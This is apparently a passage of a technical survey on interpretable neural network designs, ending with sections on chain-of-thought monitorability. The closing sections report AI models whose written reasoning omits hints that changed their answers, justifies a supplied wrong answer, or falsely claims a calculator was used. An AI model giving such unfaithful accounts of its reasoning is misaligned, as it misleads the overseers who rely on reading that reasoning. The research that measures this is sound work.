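Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested individual weights without searching for circuits. They removed a single weight and recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess at when the weight matters, such as "the current token is a number".

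To score a function *f*, they removed the weight everywhere except where *f* is true, and then everywhere except where *f* is false. If CE<sub>0</sub> is the loss of the intact model, CE<sub>f</sub> the loss when the weight works only where *f* is true, and Δ the increase in loss from removing the weight completely, then

recovery = 1 − (CE<sub>f</sub> − CE<sub>0</sub>) / Δ.

The *inverse* is the same quantity for the places where *f* is false. A good description has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0. Suppose that *f* is true on numbers and that removing a weight raises the loss from 2.3000 to 2.3010. Restoring the weight only on numbers lowers the loss to 2.3001, and restoring it only elsewhere lowers it to 2.3009. The recovery is then 0.9, above the required minimum of 0.75, and the inverse is 0.1, below the allowed maximum of 0.25. The function must also be true at no more than half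 of all positions, which rules out a function that is always true.

| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on new text | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model from the replication | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model from the replication | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

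The percentages cover only nonzero weights. Stricter testing lowers all of them but widens the relative gap between sparse and dense models. The exact rates are less certain than the ranking, since changing the language model that writes the descriptions moved the rates by up to about 30 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives 12–31% for sparse models, while a conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones.

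These results support sparse training without relying on the flawed pruning method, because removing one weight leaves the rest of the model in place. They also explain part of the dense models' poor performance, since few single weights in a dense model have a large effect and so there is little to describe. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with large effects had reliable descriptions.

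One neuron in OpenAI's model responds mainly to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. The method gave these weights separate descriptions, including one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. The label "detects numbers" is correct but leaves out how the neuron combines several narrower detectors.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also conclude that the great majority of all parameters in sparse models have explanations, but this counts the zeros as explained. In a model with 99% zeros, that share would be 99% even if nobody could describe any nonzero weight. Most of the nonzero weights still have no reliable description. The functions used to describe them use only a few neighbouring tokens, so they cannot express a condition such as "inside an open string", which some weights may depend on. A description of when a weight matters also does not explain what it contributes to the computation.

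### Making existing dense models sparser

Training a sparse model from scratch takes a lot of compute, so several groups have tried to make existing models sparse. The obvious method is to delete a trained model's least important weights, then train it a little more to recover its accuracy. Zhang tested this on an image network by removing 70% or 90% of its weights. The network's connections separated into clearer groups, but its decisions did not become simpler. The circuit for recognising one class, such as alligators, contained 15% of the nodes on average in the original network and 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points more in the pruned networks. The pruned circuits contained far fewer weights, but only because the pruned networks had fewer weights overall.

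The result shows that having few connections is not enough to make a network's decisions easier to understand. It does not contradict OpenAI's result, because deleting weights from a trained network is different from training it under a tight limit on the number of weights, and 90% sparsity is mild compared with 99.9%.

#### Bridges between a sparse and a dense model

Leo Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model to imitate a dense one, with a *bridge* before each sublayer. Each bridge is a pair of simple maps, one from the dense model's hidden state to the sparse model's and one back. Training rewards accurate translation between the hidden states. It also rewards matching the dense model's predictions when the computation starts in one model and crosses a bridge to finish in the other. This encourages the two models to do the same work at the same layer.

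In the main test, the team gave both models code with a double-quoted string. They changed the sparse model's "quote type" channel to its value for a single quote and used the bridge to make the matching change in a four-layer dense model. The dense model's probability of writing a single quote rose steeply. The team also made a similar change to a channel that marks lines such as `while True`, which end in a colon. This made the dense model more likely to write a colon after `return True`, but the effect was weaker.

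Results from two tasks on one small model are only early evidence that the method works. Like a sparse autoencoder, a bridged sparse model is a post-hoc explanation of the dense model, but it has the advantage that the connections between its layers are readable as well as its units. The team suggests training bridged models on narrow but important behaviours, such as deception or refusal, so that they don't have to imitate everything a large model does.

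#### Sparse attention after pretraining

In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026) changed the dense model itself but made only its attention sparse. In ordinary attention, every position takes at least a little information from every earlier one. The researchers added a gate to each of these links, called *attention edges*, that blocks the link completely when closed. For positions *i* and *j*, the gate is open with probability σ(q<sub>i</sub> · k<sub>j</sub>), where q<sub>i</sub> and k<sub>j</sub> are the vectors that attention already uses to compare the two positions and σ converts their dot product to a value between 0 and 1.

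Further training then minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss at or below a chosen limit. Training automatically puts more weight on closing gates when the loss is below the limit and more weight on prediction when it is above.

| Model | Loss before | Loss after | Attention edges left |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 3.48 | 3.501 | 0.22% |
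| OLMo-7B (7 billion parameters) | 2.24 | 2.287 | 0.44% |

Draye and colleagues describe this as keeping the original performance, which is nearly right. OLMo-7B's perplexity, a standard measure of a language model's uncertainty, rose by about 5%, and the sparse version remained comparable to the original on a range of standard benchmarks.

The sparse models had smaller attention circuits than the originals. In a copying task, accounting for 90% of GPT-2's preference for the right letter took 61 attention heads in the original model and 9 in the sparse one. Across the tasks tested, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5 to 97 times fewer edges. When GPT-2 completed "The opposite of 'large' is" with "small", five heads carried most of the relevant information in the sparse model, compared with more than forty in the original.

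This method has reached far larger models than sparse training from scratch, but it makes less of the model readable. It shows where information moves between tokens, but the feedforward layers that process it stay dense, and their neurons can remain polysemantic. The sequences were short, at 64 tokens for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo, so tasks that depend on many distant tokens may need more edges.

#### Splitting a matrix into sparse parts

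*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaces a dense weight matrix *W* with the product of two sparse matrices, W ≈ AB. Each column of *A* and the matching row of *B* define a new unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. A unit with 10 inputs and 10 outputs has 20 connections but stands for a block of 100 weights in the original matrix. This can make a dense matrix easier to describe if many of its weights form such blocks.

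An exact match is usually impossible with few connections, so the method minimises the error on hidden states *h* that the model actually produces:

average of ‖hW − hAB‖², with a fixed limit on the nonzero entries of *A* and *B*.

A variant approximates *W* without using data. It stays closer to the original weights, but when the factors are very sparse, it harms the model's predictions more because it devotes connections to directions that the model rarely uses.

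Yan and colleagues replaced one matrix at a time in models with up to 27 billion parameters, so nearly all of the largest model stayed unchanged. Their units gave circuits with fewer connections than *transcoders* did at the same accuracy, and needed less than 1% as much data. Transcoders are separate networks trained to imitate a feedforward layer through sparse features.

They also replaced all 48 attention and feedforward matrices in the smallest GPT-2 and compared the result with a model trained to be sparse from the start. Both had 26.8 million nonzero weights in these layers.

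| Model | Tokens of text used | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposed GPT-2 | 4.2 million | 3.90 |
| Decomposed GPT-2, with its nonzero values retrained | 20.6 million | 3.44 |
| Sparse training from scratch | 2.9 billion | 3.45 |

The small errors in each matrix add up across layers, which explains the poor result in the first row. Retraining the nonzero values corrected most of this error without adding connections. Anyone who already has a dense model would save tokens, but the comparison leaves out the text used to train GPT-2.

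On two of four tasks, circuits from the retrained model and the sparsely trained one were about equally good. On the other two, removing the sparsely trained model's circuits barely affected its performance, so those circuits did not include whatever its performance depended on. The sparsely trained model was trained on far less text than the 35 billion tokens in OpenAI's training set, and about a third of its weights in these layers were nonzero, so it is a weak stand-in for OpenAI's sparsest models.

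The units produced by a decomposition still need interpretation. When Yan and colleagues examined six important units in a circuit for comparing numbers, four responded mainly to numbers, quantities or measurements, and two to grammar or names. They caution that the units can interact and that each may have more than one meaning. A factorised model computes with these units, so they meet the first half of the computation-path test. However, the method does not train units to have meanings that a person would recognise.

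## Modular networks and separable representations

Sparse connections make a network easier to trace, but someone still has to find out which units belong together. Modular designs fix the division before training starts. Dividing a network into parts doesn't make it readable by itself, though. A part is useful to a reader as a *module* if it passes two tests:

- *One job*: a person can describe what the part does in a sentence, and the description covers everything it does.
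- *Narrow interface*: the rest of the network depends on the part only through a few known quantities, so the effects of removing it are predictable.

A spell-checker inside a word processor passes both tests, but a random tenth of a network's neurons fails both, even if an engineer stores them in a separate file.

### How a mixture of experts works

The most common modular design is the mixture of experts, which replaces a feedforward layer with many smaller networks, the *experts*, and a *router*. For each token, the router scores every expert, keeps the few with the highest scores, and turns those scores into weights *g<sub>i</sub>* that add up to 1. The layer's output is

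y = Σ<sub>i</sub> g<sub>i</sub> E<sub>i</sub>(x).

Suppose the router gives four experts scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 and keeps the top two. Their weights are e²/(e² + e) = 0.73 and 0.27, so the output is 0.73 E<sub>1</sub>(x) + 0.27 E<sub>2</sub>(x). The other two experts do not run. Most large language models now use this design because it adds parameters without adding much computation per token.

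An expert that does not run contributes exactly zero, which helps with the narrow-interface test. But each active expert reads and adds to the whole hidden state, and every later layer can use what it added.

Ordinary experts have no particular reason to pass the one-job test. Left alone, a router may send nearly everything to a few experts that did well early in training, so designers add a penalty for uneven load:

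α N Σ<sub>i</sub> f<sub>i</sub> P<sub>i</sub>,

where *N* is the number of experts, *f<sub>i</sub>* is the share of tokens that expert *i* receives, *P<sub>i</sub>* is the average probability the router gives it, and α sets the strength. With four experts and an even load, the penalty is α. If one expert takes everything, it is 4α. Human categories are not evenly sized, however. If 2% of the training text is chemistry and each of eight experts should handle 12.5% of the tokens, the penalty pushes the router to give a chemistry expert other work. Gao and colleagues make the same general point, that standard designs tune experts for load balance more than for meaning.

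Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, examined what such experts do. One language model read passages in which an expert was highly active and wrote a label for that expert, and a second model tested the label on new passages. After labelling hundreds of experts, Herbst and colleagues concluded that experts specialise in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX (a typesetting language), rather than in whole subjects such as biology.

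*RouterInterp* proposes instead that each expert handles several unrelated narrow features. For example, one expert might handle closing brackets, surnames and dates. The method finds the sparse-autoencoder features that best predict when the router picks an expert, then combines them into one description. Tests on the open model gpt-oss-20b supported this account. The two findings may be compatible, because a label based on the passages that activate an expert most can describe its main task correctly but miss the others.

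### Monet

If experts have several jobs because there are too few of them, an obvious remedy is to add more. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, trained language models with 262,144 experts in every layer. Storing that many experts separately takes too much memory. With a hidden state of 2,048 numbers, a million experts of one neuron each would need 4.3 billion weights per layer. Monet instead stores 512 first halves and 512 second halves, and combines them into 512 × 512 experts:

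E<sub>ij</sub>(x) = V<sub>j</sub> σ(U<sub>i</sub> x),

leaving out the constants. *U<sub>i</sub>* is a first half, *V<sub>j</sub>* is a second half and σ is the nonlinear function. The number of parameters therefore grows with the square root of the number of experts. This is the *horizontal* version. A *vertical* version splits each expert into left and right parts instead.

Sharing halves makes the experts less independent. If the router picks first halves 3 and 8 and second halves 7 and 9, then experts (3,7), (3,9), (8,7) and (8,9) all run, so it cannot run only (3,7) and (8,9).

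Park and colleagues trained each model on 100 billion tokens and compared it with an ordinary model with the Llama architecture. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks, which the models were tested on without worked examples in the prompt.

| Parameters (Llama / Monet) | Llama | Monet, vertical | Monet, horizontal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 770M / 850M | 46.3% | 45.3% | 44.6% |
| 1.3B / 1.4B | 48.4% | 47.8% | 46.3% |
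| 3.8B / 4.1B | 52.0% | 51.1% | 50.3% |

The vertical version scores about one point lower and has 8–10% more parameters. At the largest size, the gap grows to 1.7 points when the prompt includes five worked examples.

Some experts appear highly specific. One responds to names of US states, another to "Bay" in "Bayesian", and a third, which Park and colleagues label "Bay Areas", to "Bay" in "Bay Area". That last label is at best incomplete, because in seven of the ten examples they print for the expert, the active word is "Water", mostly in the names of organizations such as the San Diego County Water Authority.

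Removing experts is a better test because it checks both what they do and what else depends on them. Park and colleagues counted an expert as a specialist if the router favoured it at least twice as much in one subject as in any other. By this rule, OLMoE, an ordinary mixture of experts, had no specialists in any of 14 subjects. Removing Monet's specialists in a subject mainly affected that subject, lowering accuracy by 5.5 points in chemistry, 1.2 in physics and 0.8 in law. These numbers are hard to interpret because the 1.4-billion-parameter models score only about 35% on such questions, and guessing gives 25%.

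The results for programming languages are clearer. Park and colleagues measured the share of problems a code model could solve in at least one of 100 attempts. Removing the Python experts lowered that share by 30.6 percentage points for Python and by an average of 1.1 points for five other languages. Removing the experts for each of the six languages in turn lowered it by 9.1 to 30.6 points for the targeted language and by 0.6 to 1.8 points for the others.

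Toxic language was harder to remove. When Park and colleagues deleted the 4.1% of experts most associated with it, the probability of a toxic continuation to a toxic prompt fell from 93% to 77%, with no loss on the benchmarks. Deleting 14.4% reduced the probability to 56% but lowered benchmark performance by about one point. Monet therefore comes close to having a Python module but not a toxicity module, perhaps because toxic writing uses ordinary words and grammar.

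### MoE-X

Another approach keeps the number of experts small and makes their neurons easier to interpret. In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) build on the fact that a mixture of experts is equivalent to one wide layer in which most neurons are off. Unlike the usual design, their model, MoE-X, uses ReLU in its experts, so many neurons output exactly zero, and preferentially routes inputs to experts that will have few active neurons.

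The router estimates the number of active neurons, because counting them would require running every expert. It treats each expert's weights as draws from a normal distribution, which gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for the neurons' inputs. The expected number of active neurons is *D* × Φ(μ/σ), where *D* is the number of neurons and Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. For an expert with 2,048 neurons, μ/σ = −1 gives about 325 active neurons and μ/σ = −2 gives about 47, so the router ranks the expert at −2 higher.

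Yang and colleagues tested the design on models that predict the text of chess games, where the true position on the board is always known. To calculate *coverage*, they find the neuron that best tracks each fact about the board and average the scores. *Reconstruction* measures how well the board can be recovered from the neurons. All the models below use the same number of parameters per token.

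| Model | Prediction loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dense model | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense model with ReLU | 0.215 | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| Monet, horizontal | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Nearly all the gain in coverage came from using a mixture of experts instead of a dense model. Width may explain part of this gain, because coverage is measured using the best neuron for each fact, and the mixtures have 16,384 neurons per layer, compared with 4,096 in the dense models. More than half of the gain in reconstruction also came from using a mixture, and most of the rest came from ReLU, which cut the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 166. Adding ReLU alone to the ordinary mixture raised reconstruction to 0.829, while adding the new router alone raised it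 only to 0.740 and lowered coverage to 0.404.

Monet scored below the ordinary dense model on both measures of readability. Yang and colleagues suspect this is because its experts share halves and so cannot act independently. This was a limited test of Monet because it used a small chess model built by another team, but the result is a reason not to judge a design by a few striking experts.

On ordinary text, the small MoE-X model had a perplexity of 19.4, compared with 22.8 for GPT-2 and 18.4 for an ordinary mixture of experts. The medium models scored 14.8, 17.2 and 15.4 respectively. MoE-X had an advantage over GPT-2 because it used more parameters per token (180 million against 124 million for the small models, and 555 million against 354 million for the medium ones). When language models wrote and tested descriptions of 1,000 neurons, the small MoE-X did about as well as a sparse autoencoder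 trained on small GPT-2, and the medium one did better.

### Mixture of decoders

Monet and MoE-X require training a new language model. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, replace feedforward layers in finished models with a *mixture of decoders* that has tens of thousands of experts. A feedforward layer first computes neuron values *z* and then maps them back to the hidden state with a matrix *D*. The replacement keeps a dense *z* and gives each expert its own version of the second step. To save memory, each version is the shared matrix followed by a separate scaling of each output coordinate:

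output = (Σ<sub>n</sub> a<sub>n</sub> c<sub>n</sub>) ∗ (D<sup>T</sup>z),

where *a<sub>n</sub>* is the router's weight for expert *n*, *c<sub>n</sub>* is that expert's list of scaling factors, and ∗ multiplies matching coordinates.

Suppose the shared step gives (2, −1, 3). Expert 1 has factors (1, 0.5, 0.2) and weight 1, and expert 2 has factors (−0.5, 2, 1) and weight 0.5. The combined factors are (0.75, 1.5, 0.7), so the output is (1.5, −1.5, 2.1).

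Oldfield and colleagues tested the mixture of decoders on four language models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters, and compared it with transcoders that had the same number of parameters and active units. It raised the language model's loss less than the transcoders did at every level of sparsity, and its error in reproducing the original layer was up to ten times smaller. Single experts were about as good as single transcoder features at identifying known concepts, such as the topic of a news article, and at steering the model's text. However, the replacement layers are large. The one for the smallest model has 37.7 million parameters, about eight times as many as the layer it replaces.

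The design is accurate partly because it leaves more of the original computation unexplained. An active transcoder feature always adds the same vector to the hidden state, so a reader can examine that vector. An active expert in this design instead rescales the output of a dense computation that all the experts share. A reader can learn when the expert is active, but its effect depends on all the neurons in *z*. The experts may pass the one-job test in that each responds to one kind of text, but their interface remains wide.

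### Splitting the representation

Other designs leave the network's layout mostly alone and constrain the vectors that pass through it.

#### Backpack language models

Hewitt and colleagues (2023) designed *Backpack* language models, which give every word in the vocabulary several fixed *sense vectors*. To predict the next word, the model takes a weighted sum of the sense vectors of all the words so far. The weights are non-negative and depend on the context. The logit of each candidate word is a dot product with this sum, so it splits exactly into one contribution from each sense vector.

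Consider the text "The nurse said that", with invented numbers. The score below is the logit of "she" minus the logit of "he".

| Sense | Weight in context | Effect per unit of weight | Contribution | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "nurse", medical topics | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| "nurse", gender associations | 0.3 | 4.0 | 1.20 | 0 |
| All other senses | | | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Score | | | 1.35 | 0.15 |

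Setting the second sense vector of "nurse" to zero lowers the probability of "she" over "he" from 79% to 54%. Because sense vectors are fixed, the edit applies to every sentence that contains "nurse", and its effect on each logit can be predicted exactly once the weights are known.

Sense vectors affect the output only through their weights, but an ordinary transformer computes those weights, so a reader cannot see why the second sense received a weight of 0.3. The vectors also have no labels, and one vector may combine several associations. Gao and colleagues add that a sum of fixed senses may fail when words change each other's meaning, as in idioms.

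#### Codebook features

*Codebook features* (Tamkin et al., 2024) replace each hidden state with the sum of a few vectors, called *codes*, from a learned list. Small changes in the hidden state usually don't affect which codes are chosen, so the network, unlike a soft concept bottleneck, cannot store extra information in fine decimal places. Training optimizes for good predictions and for codes close to the original hidden states, and it needs no concept labels.

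This limits how much information can pass but does not guarantee that each code has only one meaning. With two active at a time, 1,000 codes can form 499,500 pairs, and training can give a pair a meaning that neither code has alone. Gao and colleagues note that the published tests cover only small models and a few tasks.

#### B-cos networks

*B-cos networks*, introduced by Böhle and colleagues (2022), change the basic operation of a neuron. An ordinary neuron with a weight vector *w* of length 1 computes ‖x‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between *w* and the input *x*. A B-cos neuron computes

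‖x‖ |cos θ|<sup>B</sup> × (the sign of cos θ).

With B = 2, an input whose cosine with the weights is 0.9 gives an output of 0.81 per unit of input length, and one whose cosine is 0.1 gives 0.01, so the ratio between them rises from 9 to 81. A neuron therefore produces a large output only when its weights closely match a pattern in the input, which tends to make the weights look like the evidence they detect. Wang and colleagues (2025) later adapted existing language models in the same way.

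The formula also equals |cos θ|<sup>B−1</sup> × (w · x), an ordinary weighted sum multiplied by a factor. For any fixed set of input values, a network of such neurons therefore reduces to a single weighted sum of its inputs, and the inputs' contributions add up exactly to the output. But these contributions do not predict how the output changes when an input changes. For example, if w = (1, 0), x = (3, 4) and B = 2, the cosine is 0.6 and the output is 1.8, all of it contributed by the first input. Setting the second input to zero changes the cosine to 1 and the output to 3. An input with a contribution of zero thus has a large effect, which violates the agreement condition of Madsen and colleagues.

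### Gradient routing

In 2024, Cloud and colleagues introduced *gradient routing*, which lets the designer decide which part of the network learns what, whereas the designs above mostly leave this to training. In ordinary training, each example produces a gradient for every weight, and each weight moves a small step against its gradient. Gradient routing first multiplies the gradients by a *mask* that depends on the example. The table shows one weight in each of two regions, with invented numbers and a step size of 0.1.

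| Training text | Gradients (A, B) | Mask (A, B) | Change in weights (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 0.4, 0.3 | 1, 0 | −0.04, 0 |
| Anything else | 0.2, −0.5 | 0, 1 | 0, +0.05 |

Both regions still take part in every prediction, but they learn separately. Knowledge of virology should therefore build up in region A, and deleting A after training should remove it. Cloud and colleagues used the method to store the digits 0–4 and 5–9 in separate halves of a representation, and to remove chosen knowledge from language models. They also found that routing only some of the relevant examples could draw related knowledge into the same region. A plausible reason is that once region A handles a topic well, little error remains for region B to learn from.

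This comes closer than an ordinary router to guaranteeing which subject a module handles, but the designer has to choose the subject and label enough data. The neurons inside region A can still be as polysemantic as those in any dense network, so the region itself is not necessarily easier to interpret. The method also does not enforce a narrow interface between regions. Region B trains with A's output present and can come to depend on it, so deleting A may harm performance on other subjects.

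### SoLU and the features it hid

A design can also make some parts of a network more readable by making others less so. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic replaced the usual nonlinear function in a transformer's neurons with the *softmax linear unit*, or SoLU:

SoLU(x)<sub>i</sub> = x<sub>i</sub> × e<sup>x<sub>i</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sup>x<sub>j</sub></sup>.

The network multiplies each neuron's value by its share of a total dominated by the largest values. A feature that strongly activates one neuron stays almost unchanged, while a feature spread thinly over many neurons shrinks. This favours putting each feature on its own neuron during training. In randomised, blinded tests, people could describe what a substantially larger share of neurons responded to.

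SoLU alone made the models worse at predicting text, so the researchers followed it with layer normalisation, which subtracts the average and rescales the result to a standard length. This recovered the performance but undid part of the constraint. The example below shows what happens to two features of equal strength in a layer of four neurons.

| Stage | Feature on one neuron | Length | Feature spread over four | Length |
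|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 2.00 | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 2.00 |
| After SoLU | (1.42, 0, 0, 0) | 1.42 | (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06) | 0.63 |
| After normalisation | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) | 2.00 | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 2.00 |

SoLU shrinks the spread feature much more than the concentrated one, but normalisation then returns both to the same length, which restores the spread feature exactly. In a real layer, this restoration works best when no single neuron is strongly active. The researchers concluded that SoLU may make some features easier to read by hiding others more deeply, though they considered it a net improvement.

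The SoLU model did less well in chess tests by Yang and colleagues, scoring 0.306 for coverage and 0.343 for reconstruction, against the ordinary dense model's 0.356 and 0.608. These results may differ from those based on the share of readable neurons because that share can rise even if many features have no readable neuron, whereas the chess scores are based on searching for each fact on a preset list.

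### Whether training brings superposition back

SoLU raises the concern that training may produce superposition wherever these designs allow it, if superposition lowers the prediction loss. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this on toy networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. One network was dense, and the others divided the 20 numbers among 4, 10 or 20 experts.

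The dense network stored more than one feature per dimension. The mixtures stayed closer to one, and having more experts reduced superposition further. But the dense network also rebuilt the features more accurately, with a loss about 0.03 to 0.08 lower, and the mixtures came close to it only when they had many experts. This supports the concern, because it shows superposition improving accuracy.

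The mixtures did not eliminate superposition either. In a smaller test with 20 features and six dimensions, the dense network stored ten features, and three two-dimensional experts together stored eight. Some features therefore still overlapped, but only with others in the same expert, which leaves fewer possible overlaps to check. Chaudhari and colleagues use "monosemantic" to mean less overlap between features, a definition that does not rule out polysemantic neurons.

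Herbst and colleagues looked for the same trend in 12 real language models. For each of 58 concepts, such as parts of speech or elements of code, they trained a probe that could use only a few neurons. In mixtures of experts, a single neuron was often nearly as good as a larger group, while dense models usually needed several neurons. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters per token, did better than the dense OLMo-7B, so total size does not explain the result. Models that run a smaller share of their experts also did better, with Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs about 6% of them, scoring higher than Mixtral, which runs 25%.

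Two features of the test favour mixture-of-experts models. It used the best probe result from any expert in any layer, which gives a model with many experts more chances to succeed. It also counted only tokens that the router had sent to the expert being probed, so a neuron could score perfectly even if most instances of the concept went to other experts.

Even so, the trend is encouraging, since nobody trained these models to be readable. Models appear to learn less superposition when extra neurons add little computation, as they do in mixtures of experts. The results of *RouterInterp* suggest that some of the sharing then moves from neurons that respond to several things to experts that perform several functions. A reader might understand every neuron in such an expert and still have no short description of the expert as a whole.

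## Text and code as readable intermediate steps

Someone has to name the parts of a sparse or modular network after training. Sentences and programs have meanings before training starts, so a system that works by writing them could avoid this step. Many leading language models already write a *chain of thought*, text in which they work on a problem before answering. How well this text explains the answer depends on whether the computation has to pass through it.

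### An easy sum and a long calculation

When asked for 7 + 5, a language model can output "12" after one *forward pass*, a single run through its layers. If asked to show its working, the model may write "7 + 3 = 10, and 10 + 2 = 12", but the answer may not depend on those words. One test is to change the 10 to 11 before the model continues. If it still answers 12, the text probably did not contribute to the answer. A model that corrects the mistake would also answer 12, so researchers also try other changes, such as removing steps.

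A model might be asked to do a calculation with 1,000 rounds, where each round squares the current number, adds the next number on a given list and keeps the last six digits. If the starting number is 1,234 and the list begins with 5 and 8, the first two results are 522,761 and 63,129. Each round after the first needs the previous round's result, and there is no obvious shortcut. A model that gets the final answer right has almost certainly written down intermediate results, and changing one of them will normally change all the later ones.

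In both cases the written text feeds into later passes, so editing it could change the output. But the model can also read the question directly at every step, which is enough for it to solve the easy sum without its written working, though not the long calculation. Real tasks fall between the two. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) reports experiments that inserted mistakes into the reasoning or paraphrased it. The models relied heavily on the text for some tasks and mostly ignored it for others.

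### Why long reasoning has to use the text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why a transformer cannot do the long calculation without writing out the steps. Inside the network, information moves only upward from layer to layer, and attention carries it forward to later positions in the text. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds that unwritten results stay in the model's memory, but only higher layers can read them. Layer 10, for example, cannot use a result from layer 40 at any later position. Once a result is written as a token, it re-enters at the bottom of the network, and all the layers can work on it again.

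Suppose a model has 60 layers and each layer could complete one round of the calculation, which is a generous assumption. The model could then complete at most 60 rounds before writing something down. To complete 1,000 rounds, it would have to write down at least 16 intermediate results, using the chain of thought as working memory.

Korbak and colleagues combine this with a second claim, that people can by default understand what the model writes. The first claim follows from the architecture, but the second depends on training, because models learn to use words roughly as people do by predicting human text. Later training could weaken this habit. The argument also allows for relevant reasoning that the model doesn't write down, and some harmful actions may need little reasoning. Korbak and colleagues therefore distinguish the *necessity* to think out loud from a *propensity* to do so, which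 is less dependable.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures a network's depth as the longest chain of simple operations, each on at most two numbers, that doesn't pass through a readable step. Adding eight numbers, for example, has a depth of three, because a computer can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then one. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the calculated depth is at most 4,490 with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 with 27 billion. Lengthening the text from about 1,000 tokens to 131,000 adds only 140 to the larger figure.

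These numbers depend on what counts as readable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that developers can apply before training. Text counts as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material people can understand, and if nobody has added new symbols or vectors to the output or changed the model to treat the tokens as some other kind of data. The rule deliberately ignores what ordinary later training does to the text, so a chain of thought that drifts into gibberish still counts as readable. A low depth therefore shows that long reasoning must use the text, but not that anyone can follow it.

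### An experiment with locked files

Models also rely on written reasoning for problems much shorter than those the depth argument covers. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) gave two small language models a folder in which some files were locked. The models had to archive the unlocked log files without touching the locked ones. The system sometimes announced that it had switched a file's lock, but not whether the file was now locked, so the model had to work out the file's current state from the history. The table shows what share of the attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one.

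| Condition | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No written reasoning | 22.8% | 15.2% |
| Reasoning before each command | 1.4–2.3% | 3.4–4.8% |

Extra computing time does not explain the improvement, since a row of dots as long as the reasoning did not produce it. An accurate table of the locks did not produce it either. When Mouseli and Moayedi substituted reasoning written for a history with one lock reversed, the models acted on that reasoning even though their input still contained the true history.

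Outdated notes could also mislead the models. In 75 cases, a file became locked after Qwen3-8B had correctly noted that it was unlocked. Without fresh reasoning, the model moved the file in 31 cases, compared with 10 when the researchers removed the notes. With fresh reasoning and the notes in place, it moved the file in 21. The written text therefore behaved like a real intermediate variable, even when it was wrong. This is strong evidence about one artificial task and two small models, but weaker evidence about what larger models do when they could complete the task without the text.

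### Reasoning that omits what moved the answer

Researchers test whether a model's stated reasoning is complete by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the hint appears in the reasoning. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question, but switches to C when the prompt adds that a professor favours C. Because the hint changed the answer, a faithful account should include it.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about 29% of the runs with a hint. In these cases, the worst model's reasoning acknowledged the hint 39.7% of the time, and the best model's did so 89.9% of the time. Models acknowledged hints that appealed to a user's or expert's opinion 53.9% of the time. Young reports that an earlier study by Chen and colleagues found acknowledgment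 rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

The exact rates are uncertain. In related work, Young classified the same 10,276 cases by three methods, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The rate also depends on which text is searched. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets this gap as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgment, but final answers are also shorter, and a keyword can appear without an admission that the hint mattered.

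Most of these questions are more like the easy sum than the long calculation. A model can use a suggested answer in a single pass, so it does not need to write the hint down. Korbak and colleagues make the general point that such tests do not separate whether a model needs to write out its reasoning from whether it tends to. The results show that a clean chain of thought is poor evidence that nothing improper influenced the answer, but they do not show that a model could hide a long plan.

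*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) also compares the reasoning steps that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes with traces of its internal computation. In one case, summarised in *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, the model was given a hard problem and a wrong answer to check. Its chain of thought justified the answer, while the trace showed it working backwards from that answer. Without the proposed answer, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, but the trace indicated a guess. The traces are themselves post-hoc explanations and can be mistaken, though here they agree with the experiments on hints.

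### GPT-6 Astra and the grading of reasoning

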